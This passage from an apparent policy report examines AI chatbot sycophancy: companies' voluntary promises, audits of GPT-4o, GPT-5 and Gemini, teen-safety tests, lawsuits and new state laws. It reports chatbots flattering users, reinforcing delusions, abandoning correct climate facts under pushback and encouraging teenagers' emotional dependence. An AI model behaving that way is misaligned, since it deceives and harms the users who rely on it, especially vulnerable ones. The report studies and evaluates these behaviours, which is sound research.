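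The companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in their sectors, and they improved more slowly than non-members after joining. King and Lenox suggest that without explicit sanctions, companies could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little to earn it. The association later required members to get outside certification.

King and Lenox could compare members and non-members on the same measure because regulators required American factories to report their toxic releases. Chatbot companies report nothing equivalent about flattery, so a researcher who wanted to repeat the study for AI would first have to build a measure.

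Nuclear power shows that self-regulation can work better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how operators accepted its judgements because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all. Poor ratings could also raise a plant's insurance costs, and a government regulator could step in if the institute failed.

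Chatbot companies have less reason to police each other. When ChatGPT flatters its users too obviously, some switch to Claude or Gemini, so a scandal at one company can help its competitors. A scandal that made people distrust all chatbots, or led to a strict law, would give the companies more of a common interest.

The possibility of a law can also explain why companies make promises in the first place. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett theorized that because campaigning for a law is expensive, companies can prevent one by improving just enough that the campaign is no longer worthwhile.

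Suppose a law against manipulative chatbots would prevent $100 million of harm and campaigning for it would cost the public $40 million. If companies voluntarily prevent $60 million of the harm, a law would prevent only $40 million more, so campaigning for it is no longer worthwhile. The public is no worse off than with the law, because it gains $60 million either way after subtracting any campaign costs. But if campaigning costs $90 million, because users are scattered and many don't notice the flattery, companies need to prevent only $10 million of the harm to make a campaign not worthwhile.

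Maxwell and colleagues found support for the theory in data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more where more people belonged to conservation groups, which presumably made the threat of regulation greater. The timing of some promises about chatbots also fits the theory. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors one day after US senators introduced a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots. However, families had already sued the company, so the bill may not have been the main reason.

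If the theory is right, companies make voluntary promises partly because they fear new laws. The promises should become weaker when a law looks unlikely, and critics who dismiss them as useless may be overlooking an effect of their own campaigns.

### What voluntary promises are good for

Companies can act much faster than legislators. OpenAI published its launch-blocking promise eight days after it began releasing the April update, and its break reminders started the day it announced them. Speed is particularly useful in addressing sycophancy because experts still disagree about what the word covers. A law written in May 2025 might have required companies to test for false agreement but not for unwarranted praise.

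Flexibility is another advantage of voluntary measures. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different methods, pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk, and follow one approach across several countries. If one company reminds users to take breaks and another trains its chatbot to end conversations gracefully, researchers can find out which helps more before either becomes compulsory. Several people told Transformer that the White House pledges were a good first step because policymakers could see prototypes of possible rules. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

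A promise also gives critics a standard that the company has already accepted. Because OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, people could say that the April update failed by the company's own rules, and not just that they disliked it. Staff can likewise cite a promise when they argue against a launch.

Courts and regulators may also be able to use a company's public promises. In the United States, a company that misleads consumers about its product can face a claim of deception, even if no law required it to make the statement. Precise promises are the most useful because "we block any model that scores above 5% on this test" is much easier to prove false than "we care about your wellbeing". This also gives a company's lawyers a good reason to prefer vague promises.

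## Audits of chatbots before and after the promises

If companies' promises about flattery have worked, their chatbots should flatter users less now than before April 2025. Outsiders have tested this by giving several models the same messages and comparing the replies. They have found clear progress in some products and little or none in others.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 with a user who is losing touch with reality

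Most researchers test models through the API because it is cheap and easy to automate. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, also tested the ChatGPT app that ordinary people use. They examined how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to someone drifting into mania, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience.

The team took 14 opening messages from an existing benchmark, Spiral-Bench. In one, the user has slept for two hours, believes the lift keeps stopping at whichever floor they think of, and asks for an ambitious plan for the day. Another model, Kimi K2, then played the user, with instructions to trust the chatbot and let itself be led into delusions, but not to steer toward them itself. Research assistants pasted the messages back and forth for 20 turns. The team tested two models, each through both the app and the API, for a total of 56 conversations.

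Two assistants graded every reply for four bad behaviours and four good ones. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances. The table shows the average total per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| – Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
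| – Flattery | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All good behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| – Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| – Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

In the app, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behaviour. In a conversation about vaccines, it told the user that they weren't imagining a conspiracy, wrote a fictional whistleblower's memo, and offered to add a fake official denial.

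GPT-5 still flattered users, though about half as much as GPT-4o did. Kirgis and colleagues describe its score of 0.78 as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply, but the score also reflects strength, so it could come from a mild compliment in four out of five replies or a strong one in every fourth. GPT-5 also rarely pushed back. In the app it did so slightly more than GPT-4o, but the difference could be due to chance. Someone developing a delusion may need a chatbot to disagree with them as well as praise them less.

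In the app, GPT-5 suggested outside help about as often as GPT-4o, but its timing was safer. GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when the user's delusions may have deepened.

The audit tested only two models, with a simulated user. The conversations were much shorter than many of those in which real people have come to harm. The team used temporary chats, so it couldn't test the effect of memory.

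### Why the app and the API gave different results

OpenAI's documentation describes the API versions in this audit as the models that ChatGPT uses. Yet GPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was 1.7 times as high through the API as in the app, and it suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the app as through the API.

The same underlying model can behave differently if a company gives it hidden instructions, filters its replies, connects it to other tools or trains the app's version further. OpenAI had announced that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a model that reasons for longer. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that it does so through the API. Some of the better replies attributed to GPT-4o in the app may therefore have come from another model.

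That can't easily explain why the gap closed as conversations went on. After about the fifteenth turn, GPT-4o reinforced delusions as much in the app as through the API. Hidden instructions that lose influence in a long conversation would fit better, but the team didn't test either explanation.

For GPT-5, the differences between the app and the API are small enough to be due to chance. Flattery differed little for either model. API tests may therefore be a reasonable guide to how much a chatbot praises people but a poor guide to how the product handles a crisis, although 14 conversations per version are too few to be sure.

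The team also found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Spiral-Bench had tested GPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025, soon after the model's release. At that point, GPT-5's bad-behaviour score on the same 14 openings was about ten times its good-behaviour score. By early October, the good behaviour outweighed the bad.

GPT-5's scores probably changed because OpenAI changed the model. The API name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", refers to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is using, so OpenAI can replace the model without changing the name. A change in the simulated user or the grader could also have altered the scores, but this is less likely because GPT-4o's results stayed about the same over those two months.

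Testers can repeat their tests, so Kirgis and colleagues are too pessimistic when they conclude that tests of AI models are "practically for naught" if the product can change the next day. Repeating tests is easy through the API but laborious in the app, where someone has to paste in every message by hand. Companies could solve this by offering researchers an API version that reproduces the app, including its hidden instructions and filters.

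### Have chatbots in general become more or less sycophantic?

One company's improvement may not reflect the whole industry. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models from 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They sent each model the 60 opening messages from the chats in their experiment. There were two messages for each of 30 decisions, and the user leaned one way in the first and the opposite way in the second. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4, counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in the model's first answer.

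Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. The average share of supporting arguments fell by 0.24 percentage points a year (*p* = 0.766). From these figures, the true trend is probably between a fall of 1.8 points a year and a rise of 1.3. By comparison, telling the chatbot to be more sycophantic raised this share by about 15 points in the researchers' experiment.

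This is evidence against the idea that competition is making chatbots increasingly sycophantic, because companies competed hard for users over this period and the survey would probably have detected a large rise. It also found no increase in how much the models agreed with users or flattered them.

The survey counts equally against the idea that promises have improved the industry. Several companies published rules against sycophancy during these years, and OpenAI's embarrassment in April 2025 warned them all. If the rules and the warning had changed chatbots in general, the share of supporting arguments should have fallen noticeably.

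Both conclusions need some caution:

- The average counts a little-used model as much as one with hundreds of millions of users, so it could hide an improvement in the most popular products.
- A straight line through all the models since 2024 isn't a test for a sudden change in the spring of 2025.
- In 27% of cases the grader found no arguments on either side, and the researchers recorded an even split. This pulls the models' scores closer together and could hide a trend.
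- Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from the API, so a newer version graded the models that the researchers added after April 2026. If the new grader counts differently, it could hide a real change among the latest models.
- The survey used the API, so it doesn't capture the instructions and filters in companies' apps. It also can't include versions that companies have withdrawn, such as HH.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested three models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings. Sycophancy changed by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction, so companies can't count on more reasoning alone to solve the problem.

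### Three generations of Gemini

Google announced in November 2025 that Gemini 3 would offer insight instead of flattery. In *The Granularity Gap*, independent researcher Keough (2026) compared Gemini 3 with the two previous generations by sending 350 provocative messages to eight versions of Gemini between October 2025 and January 2026. Some messages demanded praise for the user's intelligence, and others contained bad logic, sought approval for something unethical or claimed false expertise. An AI grader scored the 8,830 replies from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5 (enthusiastic support for a false or harmful idea).

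| Model | Average sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.94 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1.53 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 1.42 |

These averages include replies written under instructions to challenge the user's mistakes, which makes all the models look better. Without such instructions, the average was 1.90 for the 2.0 generation and 2.64 for the 2.5 generation.

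Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than its predecessor, but the best Gemini 3 model only matched Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the cheaper Gemini 3.0 Flash did slightly worse. A company can make its latest model look good by comparing it with a bad one, so readers need scores going back several generations to judge its progress.

One flaw in the audit is that its main grader, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also the model that scored best. Keough found little sign of bias towards its own models. The grader marked its own generation of models slightly more harshly after allowing for the type of message, and a model from another company, DeepSeek, gave lower scores overall. The human check was weak because the five raters included Keough and three family members. The worsening in Gemini 2.5 is large and appeared in every reanalysis, but the difference of 0.01 between the best Gemini 3 model and Gemini 2.0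 Flash is meaningless.

The audit also found that a short instruction to put truth before agreement and correct false assumptions lowered the average score across all models from 2.21 to 1.16. For messages that demanded praise, the average fell from 3.27 to 1.28. A longer instruction that required a written reasoning procedure worked less well in seven of the eight versions.

If a few sentences of instruction can do this much, companies already have the technology to make their chatbots less sycophantic. A company that doesn't use it may have a commercial reason, since Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with a chatbot that put accuracy first. It may also worry about overcorrecting and making the chatbot needlessly argumentative with someone who is right. Keough's audit shows little about whether the same instruction would do this to Gemini, because Keough used messages designed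 to provoke sycophancy.

### Do chatbots stand by the facts?

University College London and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, published a study in November 2026 that suggests factual sycophancy is still far from solved. Das reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that the study covered up to 33 leading models, nine datasets and 13 languages. The best models answered 88–96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly.

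The researchers then challenged 15 models on questions the models had answered correctly, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with invented evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and every model changed some of its correct answers. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that models even agreed that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

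Invented evidence is a hard test, since a reasonable person might also reconsider after seeing what looked like new data. But Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that about eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first disagreement, when the user had offered no evidence. That figure is a share of the changed answers, not of all objections. If a model started with 90 correct answers out of 100 and ended with 57, for example, it would have abandoned 33, about 26 of them after the first objection.

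The study tested models at one point in time, so it can't show whether they used to be worse. But its results suggest that the boiling-water conversation at the start of this report is still realistic, years after companies began promising that their models wouldn't simply tell people what they want to hear. The study also concerns factual sycophancy, the kind that companies can measure most easily.

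### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and features, rather than a separate model, and ChatGPT turns it on for users it estimates to be 13 to 17. OpenAI promised stronger protections and wrote that ChatGPT should not "encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness".

The non-profit Common Sense Media could check this because its Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After the launch, the institute confirmed that its accounts had the new mode and repeated the tests, using more than 4,000 messages in total. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s.

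Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, gives the institute's figures from before and after the launch:

| What the institute tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline when reviewers thought it necessary | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | – | More often |
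| Answers about friendship with the chatbot | – | No better |

Some protections worked, such as refusing sexual role-play. The new mode also largely dropped the follow-up questions that can keep a conversation going, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. But in other ways it kept inviting teenagers to stay, even in conversations about a crisis. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

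ChatGPT pointed the teenager towards a trusted adult in 94% of crisis messages where another person posed the risk, but rarely did so when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to discourage such attachment, which can also increase usage.

Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 messages, both in conversations of about 90 minutes. The reminders seemed to depend on the length of a single conversation rather than total time in the app, so a teenager who has ten separate half-hour chats in a day might never see one. OpenAI's original promise covered "long sessions", so the company may be keeping that promise while doing little for that teenager.

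Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media concluded in an interview that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

OpenAI rejects the findings, arguing that much of the testing took place before parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026) reports that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours. This is a serious objection to one of the institute's most alarming findings, that parents got no alerts from new accounts on which testers had discussed suicide or self-harm for up to an hour. Fowler replies that the team also saw failures well after that period.

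The objection is much weaker when applied to what ChatGPT wrote to the teenager. The institute had checked that its accounts were in the new mode, and a chatbot shouldn't need a linked parent to avoid encouraging dependence. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI didn't explain how its concerns affected these findings or answer whether it judges the product by conversation length.

Fried reports that OpenAI's own data show hotline information appeared more often to under-18s during the period. Both results could be right. More teenagers may have used ChatGPT or raised sensitive subjects, which would increase the total even if ChatGPT named a hotline in a smaller share of the conversations that needed one.

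OpenAI says that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT for Teens and that fewer than 2% spend over three consecutive hours on it. These figures are reassuring about typical teenagers, but the ones most at risk may be in the 2%. OpenAI also says that in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager took a break or left within five minutes. To show that the reminders caused this, it would need to know how many would have done so without one. It could find out by showing reminders to a random half of the teenagers whose conversations reach the same length.

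Common Sense Media's published figures also don't include the number of replies behind the hotline percentages. If the replies were independent, each round would need about 150 of them before a drop from 33% to 23% was unlikely to be chance. The organisation receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates. It says it has full editorial independence, and it did not rate OpenAI favourably in this case.

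### Companies' own scores

Companies can test a model before outsiders see it. Their own scores, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5 or Anthropic's for real conversations with Claude, can show whether a company's models are improving if it keeps the test the same. These scores can't be used to rank companies, because each company chooses its own test messages, grader and definition of sycophancy.

Independent tests soon fall behind new models. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey goes up to September 2026 and includes Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Until outsiders have tested a new model, its maker's results may be all that users have. Companies could make these results more useful by also running at least one public test and reporting the result even when it is worse than the last one.

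### Why the audits can disagree

The audits use the same word for different things, and they observe chatbots for different lengths of time.

| Audit | What counts against the model | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Praise, reinforcing delusions and other harmful replies | 20 turns |
| Survey of 102 models | More arguments for the user's leaning than against it | One answer |
| Gemini | Supporting a false, unethical or vain message | One answer |
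| UNESCO and UCL | Giving up a correct answer | Several challenges |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Missing a crisis or acting like a friend | Up to about 90 minutes |

Suppose someone tells a chatbot they are inclined to leave their job. It replies, "What a brave decision!" and then gives three arguments for leaving and three for staying. The Princeton graders would flag the praise, but the reply would be balanced by a count of arguments. Without the compliment and one of the arguments for staying, the reply would do better on the first test and worse on the second.

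Different definitions alone probably can't explain why the Princeton team found a large improvement and the survey found none, because the survey also measured flattery, and that didn't fall either. More likely, OpenAI improved between GPT-4o and GPT-5 while the industry as a whole didn't, or the improvement appears mainly in long conversations with vulnerable users.

The length of a test conversation matters because first answers can be misleading. One of the Princeton assistants noted that GPT-4o in the app recommended professional help in the first five turns, then began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh. A test of single answers would have scored it only on the good start. But long conversations are expensive, so researchers can run fewer of them and learn less about rare behaviour.

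AI graders let researchers score thousands of replies, and human graders are fallible too. In the Princeton audit, the two human assistants' flattery scores for the same replies had a correlation of only 0.21 with each other and about 0.4 with GPT-5's. All three graders agreed on the main results, even though GPT-5 was grading its own replies among others. These findings suggest that averages over many replies are fairly trustworthy, but a single score for one reply is not.

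### Can an audit show that a promise made the difference?

Between April and October 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and trained a new model. Over the same period, the public ridiculed the company, newspapers reported on users with delusions, and the parents of a teenager who had died sued it. Any of these could have made GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues reasonably take the improvement as evidence that companies can influence this behaviour, but it does not show that a voluntary promise led OpenAI to do so.

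GPT-5 came out in early August and the parents sued later that month, so their lawsuit can't have affected the model at launch, though it could have contributed to the change between August and October. The April scandal and the promise that followed it were only days apart, too close for any audit to separate their effects.

Audits can also overstate the effect of a promise made after a scandal. Companies tend to make promises when their products are at their worst, and an unusually bad version will probably be followed by a better one anyway. Gemini, for example, got worse and then recovered. If Google had made a promise in between, a comparison with Gemini 2.5 would have made that promise look effective. Researchers should include versions from before the scandal in their comparisons.

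A stronger method is to compare a company that made a promise with others that didn't:

estimated effect = change at the company that promised − change at the others

Suppose the share of sycophantic replies falls from 40% to 25% at a company that promised to reduce them and from 40% to 32% at companies that didn't. General progress in training might explain the 8-point fall at the other companies, which leaves 7 points to attribute to the promise. But if only the company that made the promise had a scandal, those 7 points also include the effect of bad publicity. The company may also have made the promise because it already knew that its next model was less sycophantic.

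Comparing groups of users within one company avoids some of these problems. OpenAI made specific promises about teenagers, so the institute could have sent the same messages from adult accounts before and after the launch. If hotline referrals had also fallen by 10 points on adult accounts, the likely cause would be a general update to ChatGPT rather than the new mode, which would be the likely cause if they had fallen only on teenagers' accounts. This would show what the new mode did, but not whether OpenAI built it to keep a promise, repair its reputation or prepare for court.

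Randomised tests have the same limit. A company can give a promised safeguard to half its users and measure the benefit, but nobody can randomly assign companies to make promises. Regular audits using the same messages would show whether chatbots' behaviour changes after a promise, a lawsuit or a new model. The Princeton results suggest auditors would need to run them at least monthly.

Outsiders cannot determine a company's motive by auditing its chatbot's replies. They would need records of the company's launch decisions, which they will rarely see unless the company publishes them, an employee leaks them or a court demands them.

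## What lawsuits, regulators and laws have added

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that an auditor would never see. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They claim, among other things, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn users (Raine and Raine, *Complaint*, 2025). They also accuse the company of putting engagement before safety, and allege that ChatGPT cultivated a relationship with Adam while drawing him away from people who could support him (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT was responsible for his death (Fortune, 2026).

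The Raines could sue without a law about chatbots because American courts have long let people claim compensation for dangerous products, and the family argues that ChatGPT is one. But they have to show that its design caused the death, which is hard to prove when someone was already in distress.

### Did companies change their products under pressure?

Officials also put pressure on companies. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* records that a US senator then demanded documents from Meta and that 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies. In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began an inquiry into how seven companies' chatbots affect children. It also asked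 how the companies make money from engagement.

In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for independent audits before release, and for auditors to be free to publish without the company's approval.

The table pairs the main episodes with related product changes.

| Pressure | Product change | Which came first? | Other likely causes |
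|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: revelations about Meta and the attorneys general's first letter | October 2025 to January 2026: Meta promises parental controls, then suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters | Pressure | Bad publicity |
| August 2025: the Raines sue OpenAI | August 2025: GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | Change | The April scandal |
| The same lawsuit | September 2025: ChatGPT gets parental controls | Pressure | News coverage of other cases |
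| September 2025: the FTC's inquiry | November 2025: Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Pressure | Families' lawsuits and a Senate bill |
| December 2025: the letter on sycophantic outputs | August 2025: OpenAI publishes GPT-5's sycophancy scores | Change | The April scandal |
| January 2026: California's companion chatbot law takes effect | August 2025: ChatGPT starts suggesting breaks | Change | Reports of users in crisis |
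| January 2026: Character.AI and Google settle with families | November 2025: Character.AI's under-18 restriction | Change | The FTC's inquiry |
| 2025–26: lawsuits over GPT-4o | February 2026: GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | Pressure | Few people still used it |
| June 2026: New York's legislature passes a chatbot bill | August 2026: OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Pressure | Earlier promises and lawsuits |
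| October 2026: eight states sue OpenAI | Too early to tell | – | – |

The change came first in four of the nine completed pairs. The law may still have influenced those changes, because a company may act when it expects a lawsuit or new legislation. California's legislators, for example, were already debating their bill when OpenAI introduced break reminders. But chatbot companies change their products so often that some improvement will follow almost any lawsuit, whether or not the lawsuit caused it.

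Most of the changes concern teenagers or people in crisis. The two changes most directly about flattery, GPT-5 and its published scores, came before the Raines' lawsuit and the letter on sycophantic outputs. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote on the day of the lawsuit that GPT-5 had already reduced sycophancy and emotional reliance, and promised stronger safeguards for long conversations. Public ridicule in April is a more likely cause of the reduced flattery than the courts.

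The newest cases could have more effect on general assistants. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states sued on 14 October, two months after a settlement between states and Meta over teenagers' use of social media. Many of the accusations resemble those against Meta. The states filed separately but share lawyers and long passages of text, so their complaints aren't independent assessments of ChatGPT.

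### Character.AI from its first lawsuit to bankruptcy

The best evidence that legal pressure changed a product comes from Character.AI. In 2024, a Florida mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and other families followed. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, after first limiting them to two hours a day. It told Fortune (2025) that it was responding at least partly to questions from regulators.

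The Kentucky Attorney General, who has sued the company, argues that the restriction applied only to open-ended chats and that a newer feature, Stories, still let minors set up romantic and explicit scenes between chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the restriction but that it raised doubts about how the company would identify minors.

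In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, settled with the families. A settlement can compensate a family years earlier than a trial would. But because these cases settled, no jury decided the main legal question, whether a chatbot designed to form attachments is a defective product, and the public won't see the evidence a trial would have brought out.

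Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed its failure on high development costs. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

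Character.AI's product had also become less appealing. 404 Media reports that users complained about a duller model, more adverts, new content filters and intrusive age checks, and attributes the changes to poor economics and regulation. BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026) notes that the company had lost its founders to Google in 2024. Lawsuits probably contributed to the collapse, but a company losing about $100 million a year might have failed without them.

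The app itself will probably survive. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the buyer of the platform, for more than $32 million. Disney is buying certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. A court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

A buyer in a bankruptcy sale can often acquire a company's assets without its liabilities. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) summarises a Wired report that Disney asked for the bankruptcy for this reason. Whatever Disney's motive, this possibility makes lawsuits a weaker deterrent. So does a lack of money. If a chatbot does $100 million of harm and its maker has only $50 million in assets, the maker can pay for at most half of the harm. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". OpenAI and Google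 can afford far larger damages, so the threat of a lawsuit should influence them more than it does a struggling start-up.

The sale also shows that a company's promises can easily be lost when its product is sold. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone buying the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the contract the company drafted for bidders. A coalition of 42 attorneys general has since argued that the buyer should have to keep Character.AI's privacy promises.

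Character.AI replies that adults' data will move with the platform only so that those users can keep using their accounts, and that no under-18 accounts will transfer. It also says the buyer is committed to its safety standards, but that commitment is voluntary too unless the judge makes it a condition of the sale.

### New York bans flattering minors

New York has gone further than courts or investigators by banning sycophancy itself. Its legislature passed the bill in June 2026, unanimously in the Assembly, according to *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, according to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

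The text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It therefore covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps. Companies may not offer minors any of 12 "unsafe" features, including:

- flattery or sycophancy,
- suggestions that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions,
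- claims to have a personal relationship with the user,
- personal opinions or emotional appeals,
- unsolicited questions about the user's emotions,
- use of personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago,
- encouragement to keep secrets or withdraw from other people,
- and replies that optimise engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails.

The other features mainly concern sexual content, self-harm and deception. The state's attorney general can also add features that simulate companionship.

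The law exempts chatbots that businesses use internally and those that only provide customer service, research help or technical assistance. A customer service or research chatbot qualifies only if it can't answer questions on other subjects. A homework tutor that will also discuss a pupil's friendships probably doesn't qualify.

A company can offer the banned features only to users it has established are adults, using an approved method. Until the state's detailed rules are in force, it can rely on a user's own word about their age only if they say they are a minor. Companies must offer at least two methods of checking, including one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the information afterwards.

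This makes a less flattering chatbot the default for everyone in New York, including adults who never prove their age. But once adults pass the age check, the law lets a company's chatbot flatter them, claim to love them and plead with them to stay.

#### Would the law stop the tactics researchers have found?

New York's ban covers the crudest ways a companion might try to keep a user who says goodbye. The companion can't plead that it needs a teenager, because that is an emotional appeal, or "grab" the user's arm, because that is pretending to be a living person. But the ban doesn't clearly cover the most effective tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, which was hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say.

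A bigger weakness of the engagement rule is that it depends on guardrails the company mostly writes itself. It bans replies that override "the covered AI companion's safety guardrails", so a company with strict guardrails can break the rule more easily than one with hardly any. The state could fix this by setting minimum guardrails.

Some of the bans could also make chatbots less helpful. If a teenager writes that they can't face school, asking how they feel might go "beyond a direct response", yet Chu and colleagues considered it a failure when a chatbot stopped asking such questions. The limit on memory could reduce sycophancy, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed more inappropriately when they had a profile of the user. But it could stop a chatbot from remembering that a teenager asking for a diet had described an eating disorder the day before.

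#### How much would breaking the law cost?

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, compensation for those harmed, and the profits a company made by breaking the law. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

The size of the fines depends on what counts as one violation, which the law doesn't define. In the earlier example of two competing companies, one gained $43 million a year by flattering users when its rival didn't. If every flattering reply is a violation, fines for 1,720 replies would cancel that gain, and a popular chatbot could produce that many in minutes. But the fine is trivial if a flattering model counts as a single violation.

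Only the attorney general can bring a case under the new law. An earlier version also let affected users sue, as the New York State Senate explained when the sponsor introduced it. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that allowing such lawsuits would create unpredictable costs and discourage useful products. The council also wanted legislators to give the state's first companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025, time to work.

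The final version of New York's law dropped private lawsuits but expanded the ban from flattery that took priority over users' safety to flattery in general. Only one office can enforce this very broad rule, so much will depend on which cases it chooses.

### California and the European Union

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, is much narrower. According to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), it mainly requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm, report each year on how often they refer people to crisis services, and remind minors to take a break every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which New York's new law doesn't allow.

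California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to suggest a break every three hours, but the reminder will reach few teenagers. OpenAI says that fewer than 2% of those using ChatGPT for Teens spend more than three consecutive hours on it. SB 243 also doesn't restrict flattery, so a chatbot could agree with everything a lonely teenager says and still comply by suggesting the breaks. Another California bill, SB 1119, proposed banning "excessively sycophantic" responses.

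The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025 and protect adults as well as children. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

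The ban on manipulation covers harm to people other than the user, which matters for sycophancy. The mother who read her daughter's diary may be content with her chatbot's support while her daughter suffers. But one piece of bad advice about a family quarrel would probably not count as causing "significant harm", and a regulator would also have to show that the chatbot used a manipulative technique and wasn't simply wrong.

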